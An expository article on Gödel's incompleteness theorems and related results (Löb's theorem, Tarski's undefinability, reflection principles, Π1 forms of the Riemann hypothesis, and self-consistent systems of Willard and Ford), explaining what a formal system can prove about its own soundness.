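# What a fixed formal system can prove about its own soundness and the complexity of its outputs

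## Formal systems, proof checking and Gödel's two theorems

A formal system is a fixed language with axioms and rules of inference, specified precisely enough that a program can check whether a text is a proof. Such systems can express nearly all of mathematics, including statements about programs and about the systems' own proofs. Several theorems limit what any one system can prove. The logician Kurt Gödel published the earliest in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems I* (1931). They show that a consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements, and that it cannot prove its own consistency. Later theorems concern what a system can prove about its own soundness (Martin Löb), the complexity of strings (Gregory Chaitin) and the running time of programs.

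### Checking a proof and finding one

A proof in a formal system is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system so that an algorithm can decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A proof can therefore be checked mechanically, by comparing each line with the axioms and the finitely many lines above it. The check always finishes and doesn't require understanding why the proof works.

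Finding out whether a sentence has a proof is harder than checking one. A program can go through all finite texts in order of length and check each one, so it will eventually find a proof if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, and in general watching it run doesn't reveal whether it will. A set is decidable if some program can determine, for every candidate, whether it belongs to the set. A set is recursively enumerable if some program can list exactly its members, which is a weaker property. The proofs of a formal system form a decidable set, but its theorems are in general only recursively enumerable.

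David Hilbert asked for a method that would decide, for any formula of basic logic, whether it is provable. Gödel remarked in a footnote that such a method would also settle the problems of Fermat and Goldbach. Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936) showed that no such method exists. Some theories do have a decision method, including Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, but they are too weak for Gödel's theorems to apply.

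### Two standard systems, and what one asks of them

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard system for the natural numbers. It has seven basic axioms about zero, the successor operation ("add one"), addition and multiplication. These seven alone form a very weak system called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. PA adds induction: for every formula φ(x), it has an axiom that if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then φ holds of every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a program can easily recognise them.

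Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) has axioms about which sets exist, such as that there is an infinite set and that the subsets of any set form a set. Mathematicians can construct numbers, functions and spaces as sets, so ZF proves a translation of every theorem of PA. Adding the axiom of choice gives ZFC, which is more than enough for ordinary mathematics.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if it proves at least one of the two for every sentence. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which for arithmetic means true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sound system is consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. A consistent system may still be unsound, because it can prove a false sentence without proving that sentence's negation. An inconsistent system is useless because it proves every sentence.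 If it proves both A and "not A", then for any sentence B, "A or B" follows from A, and B follows from "A or B" and "not A".

Two simple kinds of sentence matter most in what follows. A Π1 sentence means that every number passes some mechanical test. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is Π1 because a program can check each number by trying all the pairs. A Σ1 sentence means that at least one number passes such a test, as in "some odd number equals the sum of its proper divisors". The negation of a Π1 sentence is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence, and vice versa.

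Every true Σ1 sentence has a proof, even in Q, because one can name a number that passes the test and write out the calculation. A true Π1 sentence covers infinitely many cases, and there may be no finite argument that covers them all. However, a consistent system containing Q proves no false Π1 sentence. A false one has a counterexample, and the system proves that the counterexample fails the test, so if it also proved the sentence, it would be inconsistent.

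### Turning proofs into numbers

PA has no words for formulas or proofs, so Gödel gave each of them a number. In his scheme, each symbol has a code, with 1 for "0" and 3 for the successor sign "S", and a string with codes n₁, n₂, n₃, … gets the number 2^n₁ · 3^n₂ · 5^n₃ and so on through the primes. The term "S0", which denotes the number one, has the number 2³ · 3¹ = 24, and factoring 24 recovers the string. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it can be coded as a single number in the same way. Any other coding works if a program can translate in both directions. Today, for example, one could read a text file as one long binary number.

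Checking a proof now becomes a calculation with numbers, and arithmetic can describe any calculation. For a given system T there is a formula Proof(x, y) that holds exactly when x codes a proof in T of the sentence with number y. For any two particular numbers, Q already proves the formula or its negation, whichever is true. Writing ⌜φ⌝ for the number of the sentence φ, one defines the provability predicate and the consistency sentence like this:

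Prov(y) is the formula ∃x Proof(x, y)

Con(T) is the sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝)

"φ has a proof in T" is therefore a Σ1 sentence. Con(T) is Π1 because it means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. Runs of programs can be coded as numbers in the same way. "Program P halts" is Σ1 because it means that some number codes a complete, halting run of P, and its negation, "P never halts", is Π1.

### The first theorem from the halting problem

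The halting problem is to write a program that decides, for any program and any input, whether that program halts on that input. The problem's name, and apparently its first explicit statement, come from a 1958 book by Martin Davis, as Lucas (2021) explains in *The origins of the halting problem*. Textbooks usually credit Turing's 1936 paper with the proof that no such program exists. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) examine that attribution in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* and reach a nuanced conclusion.

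To prove this, suppose that a program H always gave the right answer. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p, uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it halts exactly when H outputs that it does not, so H is wrong about D.

Gödel's first theorem follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. Suppose that T is sound and proves every true sentence of the form "program P never halts on input x". Then, for any P and x, we could alternate between running P on x for one more step and checking whether one more text is a proof in T that P never halts on x. If P halts, we would eventually see it halt. If it doesn't, we would eventually find a proof, which we could trust because T is sound. This procedure would solve the halting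 problem, which is impossible. So if T is sound, some program runs forever on some input, but T cannot prove that it does. T cannot prove that the program halts either, since that would be false. Lafitte's *Gödel Incompleteness Revisited* gives the same argument for any set that is enumerable but not decidable.

So far the argument shows only that an unprovable truth exists, and it assumes that T is sound. Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, gives a specific unprovable truth and assumes only that T is consistent. Let M be a program that takes the text of a program x, searches for a proof in T that x never halts on its own text, and halts if it finds one. Suppose M is run on its own text. If T proved that M never halts on this input, M would find the proof and halt. T would then prove that M halts, because that is a true Σ1 sentence, and T would be inconsistent. So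 if T is consistent, M runs forever on its own text and T does not prove that it does.

T could be consistent and still prove, falsely, that M halts. To exclude this, one has to assume that T proves no false Σ1 sentences, a condition called Σ1-soundness. Gödel used a somewhat stronger condition, ω-consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by choosing a different sentence. In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, Aaronson gets the same result from programs, by an argument that he later learned was essentially in a 1967 textbook by Stephen Kleene. The argument uses a "guesser", a program that always halts and correctly predicts the answer of any yes-or-no program that halts. Its guess about a program that runs forever can be anything. No guesser can exist, because if one did, somebody could write a program that takes a program's text, obtains the guess about what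 that program answers when given its own text, and returns the opposite. Run on its own text, this new program would halt and prove the guess wrong. But a system that was both consistent and complete would provide a guesser, since one could search for a proof or a disproof of "this program answers yes". The search would always end because the system is complete, and the result would be right whenever the program halts because the system is consistent and also proves the true outcome of every finished run.

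### Gödel's own sentence

Gödel did not have programs to work with in 1931, and he built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. The construction looks like a trick, but every step is ordinary arithmetic. Let sub(n) be the number of the sentence that one gets by taking the formula with number n and putting the numeral for n in place of its free variable. Let A(x) be the formula ¬Prov(sub(x)), and let m be the number of A(x). The Gödel sentence G is A(m). It results from putting the numeral for m into the formula with number m, so its own number is sub(m). And what A(m) means is that the sentence with number sub(m) has no proof in T. T can verify this calculation, so it proves

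G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

Gödel insisted that nothing here is circular. The sentence concerns the provability of one definite formula, described by a calculation, and that formula turns out to be the sentence itself only when the calculation is done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions about the popular gloss that G "says of itself" that it is unprovable, because the displayed equivalence gives the two sides the same truth value but not the same meaning.

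If T proves G, then some number codes that proof, so T proves Prov(⌜G⌝). By the equivalence, T then proves ¬G, so it is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, so G is true. If T is also Σ1-sound, it does not prove ¬G. Avigad's sentence "M never halts on M" has the same structure, with a search for a proof in place of the provability predicate.

The theorem concerns one system at a time, so it does not show that there are truths nobody can ever prove. If G is added to T as a new axiom, the enlarged system proves G in one line. The enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence, as does every further extension whose axioms a program can recognise.

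### The second theorem

The argument just given, that if T is consistent then G has no proof in T, is about finite texts, so it becomes arithmetic once texts are coded as numbers. If T has enough arithmetic to carry out the argument, T proves Con(T) → G. A proof of Con(T) in T would then give a proof of G in T. By the first theorem a consistent T has no proof of G, so it has no proof of Con(T) either.

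To make this exact one needs to know which facts about provability T must be able to prove. The usual list goes back to Hilbert and Paul Bernays and, in its modern form, to Löb, who drew it up in 1955 for a theorem about sentences of the form "if T proves φ, then φ". For all sentences φ and ψ:

- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝).
- D2: T proves Prov(⌜φ → ψ⌝) → (Prov(⌜φ⌝) → Prov(⌜ψ⌝)).
- D3: T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜φ⌝)⌝).

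D1 holds because every proof has a number, and T can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof. D2 amounts to joining two proofs and adding one line. D3 is D1 formalized and proved within T. The derivation from these three conditions takes four steps.

1. T proves G → ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). By D1 and D2 it also proves Prov(⌜G⌝) → Prov(⌜¬Prov(⌜G⌝)⌝).
2. By D3, T proves Prov(⌜G⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜G⌝)⌝).
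3. So T proves that if G is provable, then a sentence and its negation are both provable, and with them 0 = 1. In symbols, T proves Prov(⌜G⌝) → ¬Con(T).
4. Contraposing, T proves Con(T) → ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), and hence Con(T) → G.

Gödel only sketched this argument in 1931, and filling in the details is laborious. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked both theorems in Lean 4, a proof assistant (software for writing proofs and checking them by machine). Lawrence Paulson had already checked both in another proof assistant, Isabelle, but for a theory of finite sets. Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier complete version that stays within arithmetic. Machine checking requires every hypothesis to be explicit, and the second theorem needs the following.

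A program must be able to list the axioms. Saitou and Noguchi require slightly more, a program that decides whether a sentence is an axiom, but the difference doesn't matter because any listable set of axioms can be replaced by a decidable one with the same theorems. Without some such condition the theorem fails, because taking every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom gives a complete and sound theory whose proofs no program could check.

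T must contain enough arithmetic, which in their version means the basic laws of addition, multiplication and order, together with induction for Σ1 formulas. This fragment of PA is called IΣ1. A system in another language, such as ZF, qualifies if it can interpret IΣ1. The first theorem needs far less arithmetic and no induction. Saitou and Noguchi prove it for systems that contain only the correct sums and products of particular numbers, the fact that distinct numbers are unequal, and a list of the numbers below each number.

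The second theorem requires that T be consistent and that the sentence it fails to prove use a standard provability predicate, one built step by step from the definition of a proof so that D1 to D3 hold. Rosser's proof used a modified predicate, on which φ counts as provable if it has a proof and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. For a consistent system, this predicate picks out the same sentences as the ordinary one, yet T can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. Some number k codes a proof of 0 ≠ 1 in T, so a proof of 0 = 1 could count only if its number were no greater than k. T can check those numbers one by one and confirm that none codes such a proof. The second theorem therefore depends on how one writes the consistency sentence as well as on which sentences are provable, and the logician Sergei Artemov disputes that Con(T) is the right way to write it.

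The theorem also gives the promised example of a consistent but unsound system, namely PA with ¬Con(PA) added as an axiom. If this system were inconsistent, PA would prove Con(PA), which is impossible if PA is consistent. So the new system is consistent, but its added axiom falsely states that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.

### Why a proof of one's own consistency would be poor evidence

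Even if the second theorem were false, a proof of Con(T) in T would not be evidence that T is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including Con(T). By the second theorem, any T that meets the hypotheses and proves Con(T) is inconsistent. Gödel pointed out that his argument is constructive, so anyone who found a proof of Con(T) in T could convert it into an explicit contradiction.

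Hilbert hoped to justify the strong and doubtful parts of mathematics by using elementary methods that nobody doubts to prove them consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, no part S of a consistent system T can prove Con(T), because T would then prove Con(T) too and be inconsistent. Gödel was cautious about what this meant for Hilbert's plan, and allowed that there might be elementary proofs that the systems he studied could not express. Stronger systems can still provide consistency proofs. ZF proves Con(PA), for example, by constructing the set of natural numbers and showing that PA's axioms are true of it, but a reader who doubts PA has little reason to be reassured by ZF, which assumes much more.

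## What a proof guarantees, and why a system cannot assert it of itself

A proof checker can confirm that a text is a proof in a system T, but whether the proof guarantees that the theorem is true also depends on T. How much we need to assume about T depends on the form of the theorem. For a Π1 sentence, it is enough that T is consistent and contains basic arithmetic (Q), because T can then refute any false Π1 sentence by checking a counterexample, and a consistent system cannot prove a sentence it refutes.

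The argument works even if some of T's axioms are false. PA + ¬Con(PA) has a false axiom, but it is consistent, so all its Π1 theorems are true. In the 1920s Hilbert used similar reasoning to explain why consistency proofs would matter. If someone proved Fermat's last theorem using infinite sets, one could rely on the result as long as the axioms about those sets were consistent, whether or not such sets exist.

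### Theorems that need more than consistency

A proof that a program halts is less secure, because "program P halts" is a Σ1 sentence, and a consistent system can prove false Σ1 sentences. Let P be a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. The system PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that P halts, but P runs forever, since PA is consistent. The system proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and for each particular number k it also proves, by calculation, that k does not. No contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of these facts. The system also proves its own inconsistency, since any contradiction in PA is a contradiction in every extension of PA.

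To infer from a proof in T that a program really halts, one has to assume that T is Σ1-sound. A Σ1-sound system cannot prove its own inconsistency, a result that Saitou and Noguchi include in their Lean proof of the second incompleteness theorem. Together with that theorem, this means that a Σ1-sound T proves neither Con(T) nor its negation. Σ1-soundness also covers sentences of the form "for every n there is an m such that…", provided a program can check the condition on n and m. "This program halts on every input" and "there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime" both have that form. If T proves such a sentence, it proves a Σ1 sentence for each particular n, and all of those are true because T is Σ1-sound.

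### The Riemann hypothesis as a Π1 sentence

Some famous statements are Π1 although they don't look it. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for complex numbers s with real part above 1 is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and which has a unique smooth extension to every other s except 1. The extended function is zero at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. There are infinitely many of these other zeros and they are complex numbers, so it isn't obvious how a program could test the hypothesis one case at a time. But the hypothesis is equivalent to some inequalities about whole numbers.

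Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a short one. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if, for every n ≥ 1,

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · log(Hₙ).

For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. The proof compares both sides with e^γ · n · log log n, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, and uses two results of Guy Robin. If the hypothesis is true, σ(n) is at most this quantity for all n ≥ 5041, and Lagarias's bound is larger than the quantity. A computer check covers the smaller n. If the hypothesis is false, then for infinitely many n, σ(n) exceeds the quantity by at least C · n · log log n / (log n)^β, for some constants C > 0 and β < 1/2. Lagarias's bound exceeds the quantity by at most 7n / log n, which is less than that amount for large enough n,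 so the inequality fails for some n.

The right side is generally irrational, so a program can only compute it to a limited number of digits. But if σ(n) exceeds the bound, a calculation with enough digits will show it. The test therefore takes a pair (n, d), computes the bound to d digits, and fails the pair if this is precise enough to show that σ(n) is larger. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that every pair passes, which is a Π1 sentence because pairs of numbers can be coded as single numbers.

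Martin Davis, Yuri Matiyasevich and Julia Robinson had found a version in 1976 that needs no approximation. Nayebi (2023), in *On the Riemann Hypothesis and Hilbert's Tenth Problem*, works through its proof. For each m, take the least common multiple of 1, 2, …, m, and let δ(n) be the product of these for all m below n. For example, δ(5) = 1 · 2 · 6 · 12 = 144. The hypothesis is equivalent to

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/δ(n) − n²/2)² < 36n³ for every n ≥ 1.

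Both sides are fractions, so a program can compare them exactly. For n = 5 the left side is about 48 and the right side is 4500. The sum of fractions is within 1 of log δ(n), which equals n²/2 plus some smaller terms and one term for each zero ρ of the zeta function (other than the negative even integers). The size of each zero's term is proportional to n raised to the power 1 + the real part of ρ. If all these real parts are 1/2, log δ(n) differs from n²/2 by less than 5n^(3/2), and the inequality follows. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every n, none of these zeros has real part above 1/2, and since they are symmetric about 1/2, none has real part below it either. A program that tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first failure, therefore halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

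In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude and written in Lean. It passed every machine check that Rubinstein ran on it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One can conclude from this that the hypothesis is true without believing everything that Lean's axioms imply. The step from the hypothesis to the 1976 inequality is ordinary analysis, which Lean's system can also prove, so the system proves a Π1 sentence. If the system is consistent, that sentence is true, and the Riemann hypothesis follows by the equivalence. *Undecidability, Chaos and Universality in Arithmetic Terms* (2026) makes the same point about set theory, that if ZFC proves the hypothesis, then either ZFC is inconsistent or the hypothesis is true.

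In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, written on the day of the announcement, Aaronson (2026) bet that the proof would stand but mentioned two known worries about Lean. The first was that its underlying theory might be unsound. For this theorem consistency is enough, so that worry matters only if the theory is inconsistent. The second was that the kernel, the small program that checks every proof, might have bugs. The Π1 argument doesn't help with that, because a faulty kernel might accept a text that is not a proof.

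### Tarski's theorem and the reflection principle

People who rely on a system usually assume that everything it proves is true, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. The system's own language cannot express this assumption as the single sentence "for every sentence x, if x is provable, then x is true". Provability is expressible in arithmetic, but Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula True(x) holds of exactly the numbers that code true arithmetical sentences.

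The proof uses a general form of Gödel's construction, the diagonal lemma. Gödel started from the formula "x is not provable" and built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. The same steps work for any formula A(x) and give a sentence ψ for which T proves ψ ↔ A(⌜ψ⌝). If True(x) existed, applying the lemma to ¬True(x) would give a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(⌜L⌝). Then L would be true if and only if it was not true, which is impossible.

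Tarski's theorem rules out defining truth for a whole language within that language, but narrower definitions remain possible. ZF can define truth for arithmetical sentences, because its language is richer than that of arithmetic. Arithmetic can define truth for its own Σ1 sentences, since a Σ1 sentence is true if and only if Q proves it. More generally, for any fixed n, arithmetic can define truth for the sentences in which "for every" and "there is" alternate at most n times.

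Without a truth predicate, logicians express soundness by an infinite set of sentences, the reflection principle. From here on, □φ abbreviates Prov(⌜φ⌝), the sentence that T proves φ. Local reflection consists of the sentence

□φ → φ

for each sentence φ. Uniform reflection has one sentence for each formula φ(x) with a free variable:

∀x (□φ(ẋ) → φ(x)),

where ẋ stands for the numeral of x, so that □φ(ẋ) means that T proves the instance of φ for that number. The uniform form lets one go from "T proves every instance" to "every instance is true" in one step. Take for φ(x) the formula "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that each instance is provable in T. If x codes no such proof, a calculation shows this. If x does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. Uniform reflection for this formula then yields that no x codes a proof of 0 = 1, which is Con(T).

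Local reflection also implies Con(T), by taking 0 = 1 for φ. The converse holds for Π1 sentences. If φ is Π1, then ¬φ is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence, and a system T with enough arithmetic proves that if ¬φ is true, then T proves ¬φ. So T proves that if φ were provable but false, T would be inconsistent, or in symbols, Con(T) → (□φ → φ). This is the argument from the beginning of the section, carried out within T. T can thus prove that its Π1 theorems are true if it is consistent, but by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that it is consistent.

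### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that is equivalent in T to its own provability, the opposite of Gödel's. It was unclear whether such a sentence is provable. Löb showed in 1955 that it always is, and Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, present his general theorem as the answer to Henkin's question. For any sentence φ,

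if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof needs the diagonal lemma and the three derivability conditions used for the second incompleteness theorem. By D1, if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. D2 is □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ), and D3 is □φ → □□φ. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ. T then proves each of the following lines.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the choice of ψ.
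2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by D1 applied to one direction of line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the supposition that T proves □φ → φ.
8. ψ, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □ψ, by D1 applied to line 8.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The sentence ψ is similar to the one in Curry's paradox, "if this sentence is true, then φ". With an unrestricted notion of truth, that sentence can be used to prove anything. If it is true, then what it states holds and its condition is met, so φ follows. This shows that φ holds if the sentence is true, which is what the sentence states, so the sentence is true and φ holds. With provability in place of truth, the same reasoning only reaches line 6, which states that φ is provable if ψ is. Getting from there to φ requires the proof's supposition,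 which is first used at line 7.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1. T refutes 0 = 1, so □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. Löb's theorem also follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The new system proves that φ has no proof in T. It also proves that any contradiction in the new system could be turned into a proof of φ in T, so it proves its own consistency. By the second theorem, the new system is inconsistent, and therefore T proves φ.

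T can carry out the proof of Löb's theorem, so it proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) takes φ to be the sentence 0 = 1 and concludes that T proves Con(T) → ¬□Con(T), which is the second incompleteness theorem for T.

### Machine-checked proofs of Löb's theorem

The ten lines are short because most of the work is in proving the derivability conditions. The third, D3, is the hardest to prove. Hilbert and Bernays had the first two, and Löb introduced D3, according to *A note on derivability conditions* (2019). D3 does not follow from D1, Paulson warns in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), though it looks like a restatement of it. D1 concerns actual proofs, and one can establish it by going through such a proof step by step, whereas D3 is a theorem of T about every number x that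 might code a proof. To prove D3, Paulson had to prove within the formal system a version of the fact that every true Σ1 sentence has a proof.

After that, proving Löb's theorem took little extra work. *Löb's Theorem* (Bailitis, 2024) derives it from Paulson's results in Isabelle by essentially the ten steps above. It adds about 100 lines, 60 for the theorem and 40 for preliminary facts.

Bailitis and colleagues also looked for an easier approach in another proof assistant, Rocq. For the first incompleteness theorem, one can avoid most of the coding of proofs by assuming that arithmetic can represent every function definable in Rocq. This assumption gives a predicate such that, for each particular sentence φ, T proves "φ is provable" if and only if T proves φ. They derived Tarski's theorem from the assumption, but it is not enough for Löb's theorem, because D2 and D3 need general facts about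 proofs and the assumption only gives facts about particular cases. For the function that adds one, for example, it gives a formula and, for each particular n, a proof that the formula relates n to n + 1, but no proof that the formula relates every x to x + 1. Their Rocq proof of Löb's theorem therefore takes the three conditions as hypotheses. They also defined a provability predicate for an extension of PA with built-in operations on lists, and verified D1 and D2 for it, but not D3.

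Saitou and Noguchi had verified all three conditions for ordinary arithmetic in Lean by September 2024, when they completed their proof of the second incompleteness theorem. They also proved Löb's theorem and the version of it that T proves about itself. Their library, *Foundation*, includes Tarski's theorem as well.

### What Löb's theorem excludes and what it leaves

If T proves φ, it also proves □φ → φ, since anything implies a theorem. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already proves. PA, for example, can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA proves the conjecture. A consistent T also cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable in T. If T proved ¬□φ, it would prove □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem it would prove φ, and then by D1 it would prove □φ, contradicting its consistency.

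None of this prevents T from using a particular proof. For every number k and every sentence φ, T proves

Proof(k, ⌜φ⌝) → φ.

For each fixed number k, T proves "if k codes a proof of φ, then φ". If k does code a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and the implication follows. If it does not, T proves this by calculation, and the implication holds because its condition is false. T can also prove the statement for all proofs up to a fixed length at once by checking the finitely many candidates, although that may take a very long proof. But T cannot in general prove it for every x, because "for every x, if x codes a proof of φ, then φ" is equivalent to □φ → φ.

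The restriction matters when one knows that a proof of φ exists but does not have it. If one has the proof, no reflection principle is needed, since the proof is already a derivation of φ in T. But T generally cannot infer φ from only the information that a proof exists. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* (Grigoryan, 2026) applies this to an agent that wants to approve its successor's actions in advance, on the grounds that the successor will act only on proofs.

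PA can, however, prove the soundness of large parts of itself. Andrzej Mostowski showed in 1952 that PA proves Con(F) for every finite set F of its axioms. Since F is finite, its axioms have limited complexity. By a theorem of Gerhard Gentzen, one can rewrite any proof of a contradiction from F so that every formula in it stays within a fixed limit of complexity. PA can define truth for formulas within that limit, which Tarski's theorem allows. It then proves by induction on the length of the proof that every line is true, so the last line cannot be 0 = 1. The induction uses a formula more complex than those in F, but PA has an induction axiom for every formula.

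By the same argument, PA proves reflection for F, meaning that it proves "if F proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. Any particular proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some finite part F whose soundness PA can establish in this way. But PA does not prove the general statement "every finite part of PA is consistent", which is equivalent to Con(PA) because a contradiction in PA would also use only finitely many axioms.

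It follows that no finite list of axioms has the same theorems as PA, if PA is consistent. If there were such a list, PA would prove everything on it from finitely many of its own axioms. Those axioms would then prove all of PA's theorems, including their own consistency, contrary to the second incompleteness theorem. The same reasoning applies to ZF, which also proves the consistency of each of its finite parts. But the set theory NBG has the same theorems about sets as ZFC and only finitely many axioms, because it adds classes, collections that may be too large to be sets. NBG is one of its own finite parts, so if it is consistent, it cannot prove the consistency of each of them.

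## Systems that prove some form of their own consistency

Gödel's second theorem concerns consistent systems that use classical logic, contain enough arithmetic and express their consistency as Con(T), a sentence written with a standard provability predicate. Logicians have dropped each condition except consistency, and some of the resulting systems prove a statement that resembles an assertion of their own consistency. The value of such a proof depends on which condition the system drops.

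### Changing the provability predicate

Rosser's predicate disregards a proof of φ if a smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. T can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense, which Saitou and Noguchi also verified in Lean. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a simpler predicate, "φ is provable and φ is not the sentence 0 = 1". T immediately proves that 0 = 1 does not satisfy it. If T is consistent, exactly T's theorems satisfy each predicate.

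These predicates do not satisfy all the derivability conditions. Grobner's predicate violates D2, the condition that if φ → ψ and φ are provable, so is ψ. When φ is 0 = 0 and ψ is 0 = 1, T proves that, in the new sense, φ is provable and ψ is not. If D2 held, T could then prove that φ → ψ has no proof, which amounts to Con(T). Rosser's predicate satisfies D1, so it must violate D2 or D3; otherwise the second theorem would apply to it.

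Rosser's version of consistency means only that no proof of 0 = 1 comes before the first proof of 0 ≠ 1. Because 0 ≠ 1 has a very short proof, this is also true of most inconsistent systems, such as one whose shortest contradiction is a thousand pages long. Rosser's version therefore does not express consistency, and someone who doubts that T is consistent learns nothing from a proof of it. Philosophers, most notably Michael Detlefsen, have debated whether D1 to D3 are essential to the notion of provability, but this conclusion does not depend on the answer.

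### Weakening the arithmetic

The logician Dan Willard designed systems that assume less about numbers. Their basic operations include subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than their inputs, and some versions also have addition. Multiplication is only a relation, with "x · y = z" expressed by saying that z divided by x is exactly y, so every arithmetical formula still has a translation. The systems can prove that if x · y = z then y · x = z, but not that every x and y have a product, or even that every number has a square.

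Willard's systems can still prove all of PA's Π1 theorems, in a form suited to their language, according to *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018). If PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, for example, so do they. The versions with addition also prove that there are infinitely many primes. This follows from PA's theorem that there is always a prime between n and 2n, which is Π1 because a program can check it for each n.

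Willard's systems include their own consistency as an axiom. The axiom states that 0 = 1 cannot be derived from the other axioms together with this one, and the diagonal lemma lets it refer to itself in this way. Adding a similar axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Willard used ordinary mathematics, outside his systems, to prove that they are consistent even with this axiom.

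Multiplication matters because it produces large numbers quickly. Starting from 2, n doublings give a number with about n binary digits, while n squarings give one with about 2^n digits. The proof of the second incompleteness theorem needs codes for proofs about other proofs, and these are much larger than the codes of the original proofs. Willard's systems cannot prove that numbers of the required size always exist.

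The consistency axiom also uses a restricted notion of proof. An ordinary proof can establish a lemma and then use it, a step called a cut. Willard mainly uses semantic tableaux, which have no cuts. A tableau starts from the negation of the sentence to be proved and breaks it into simpler parts until every branch contains a contradiction. Gentzen showed that cuts can be removed from any proof in pure logic, so tableaux prove the same theorems, but the proof may become enormously longer. Willard's systems cannot prove that the longer proof always exists, so they cannot derive "no ordinary proof proves 0 = 1" from "no tableau proves 0 = 1". The 2018 paper allows cuts only for simple lemmas. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) surveys other restricted consistency statements that behave differently from Con(T).

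Willard also found systems that prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs, but these cannot prove that every number has a successor. Robert Solovay, extending work by Pavel Pudlák, showed that no consistent system with a few basic laws of arithmetic can prove both. A counterpart of Löb's theorem also applies to systems that prove their own consistency. If such a system is consistent and proves all of PA's Π1 theorems, there is some Π1 sentence φ for which it cannot prove "if φ is provable, then φ".

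Unlike Rosser's sentence, Willard's axiom is false if the system is inconsistent, so it expresses consistency. But the reason to believe it is Willard's proof, which uses more mathematics than the systems contain. The systems are also too weak for much reasoning about programs. For instance, they cannot prove that a program for multiplying two numbers always halts.

### Giving up excluded middle

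Bryan Ford's reflective grounded arithmetic (RGA) keeps multiplication but gives up classical logic. In RGA, a sentence has a truth value only if some computation settles it. *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) defines "for every x, A(x)" as true if RGA's own proof search finds a proof of A(x) for an unspecified x, false if the search refutes A for some particular number, and neither true nor false otherwise. RGA proves that all sums and products exist, and Ford proved RGA consistent in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

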